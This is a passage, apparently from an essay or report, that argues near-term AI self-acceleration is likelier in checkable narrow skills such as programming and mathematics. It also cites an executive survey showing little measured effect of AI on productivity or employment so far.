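In the near term, they think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones. AI can practise programming and mathematics on problems whose answers a computer can check, and they expect similar progress in computational chemistry. Work that is harder to check, or that depends on data nobody has collected, may improve much more slowly. However, a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

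The effect on the wider economy still looks small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and others. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Most of the three years they looked back on came before AI agents could do long tasks, so the survey is weak evidence about what the newest systems will do. It does fit Albright's finding, about Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, that the benefits of computing appeared first and most strongly in computing itself.
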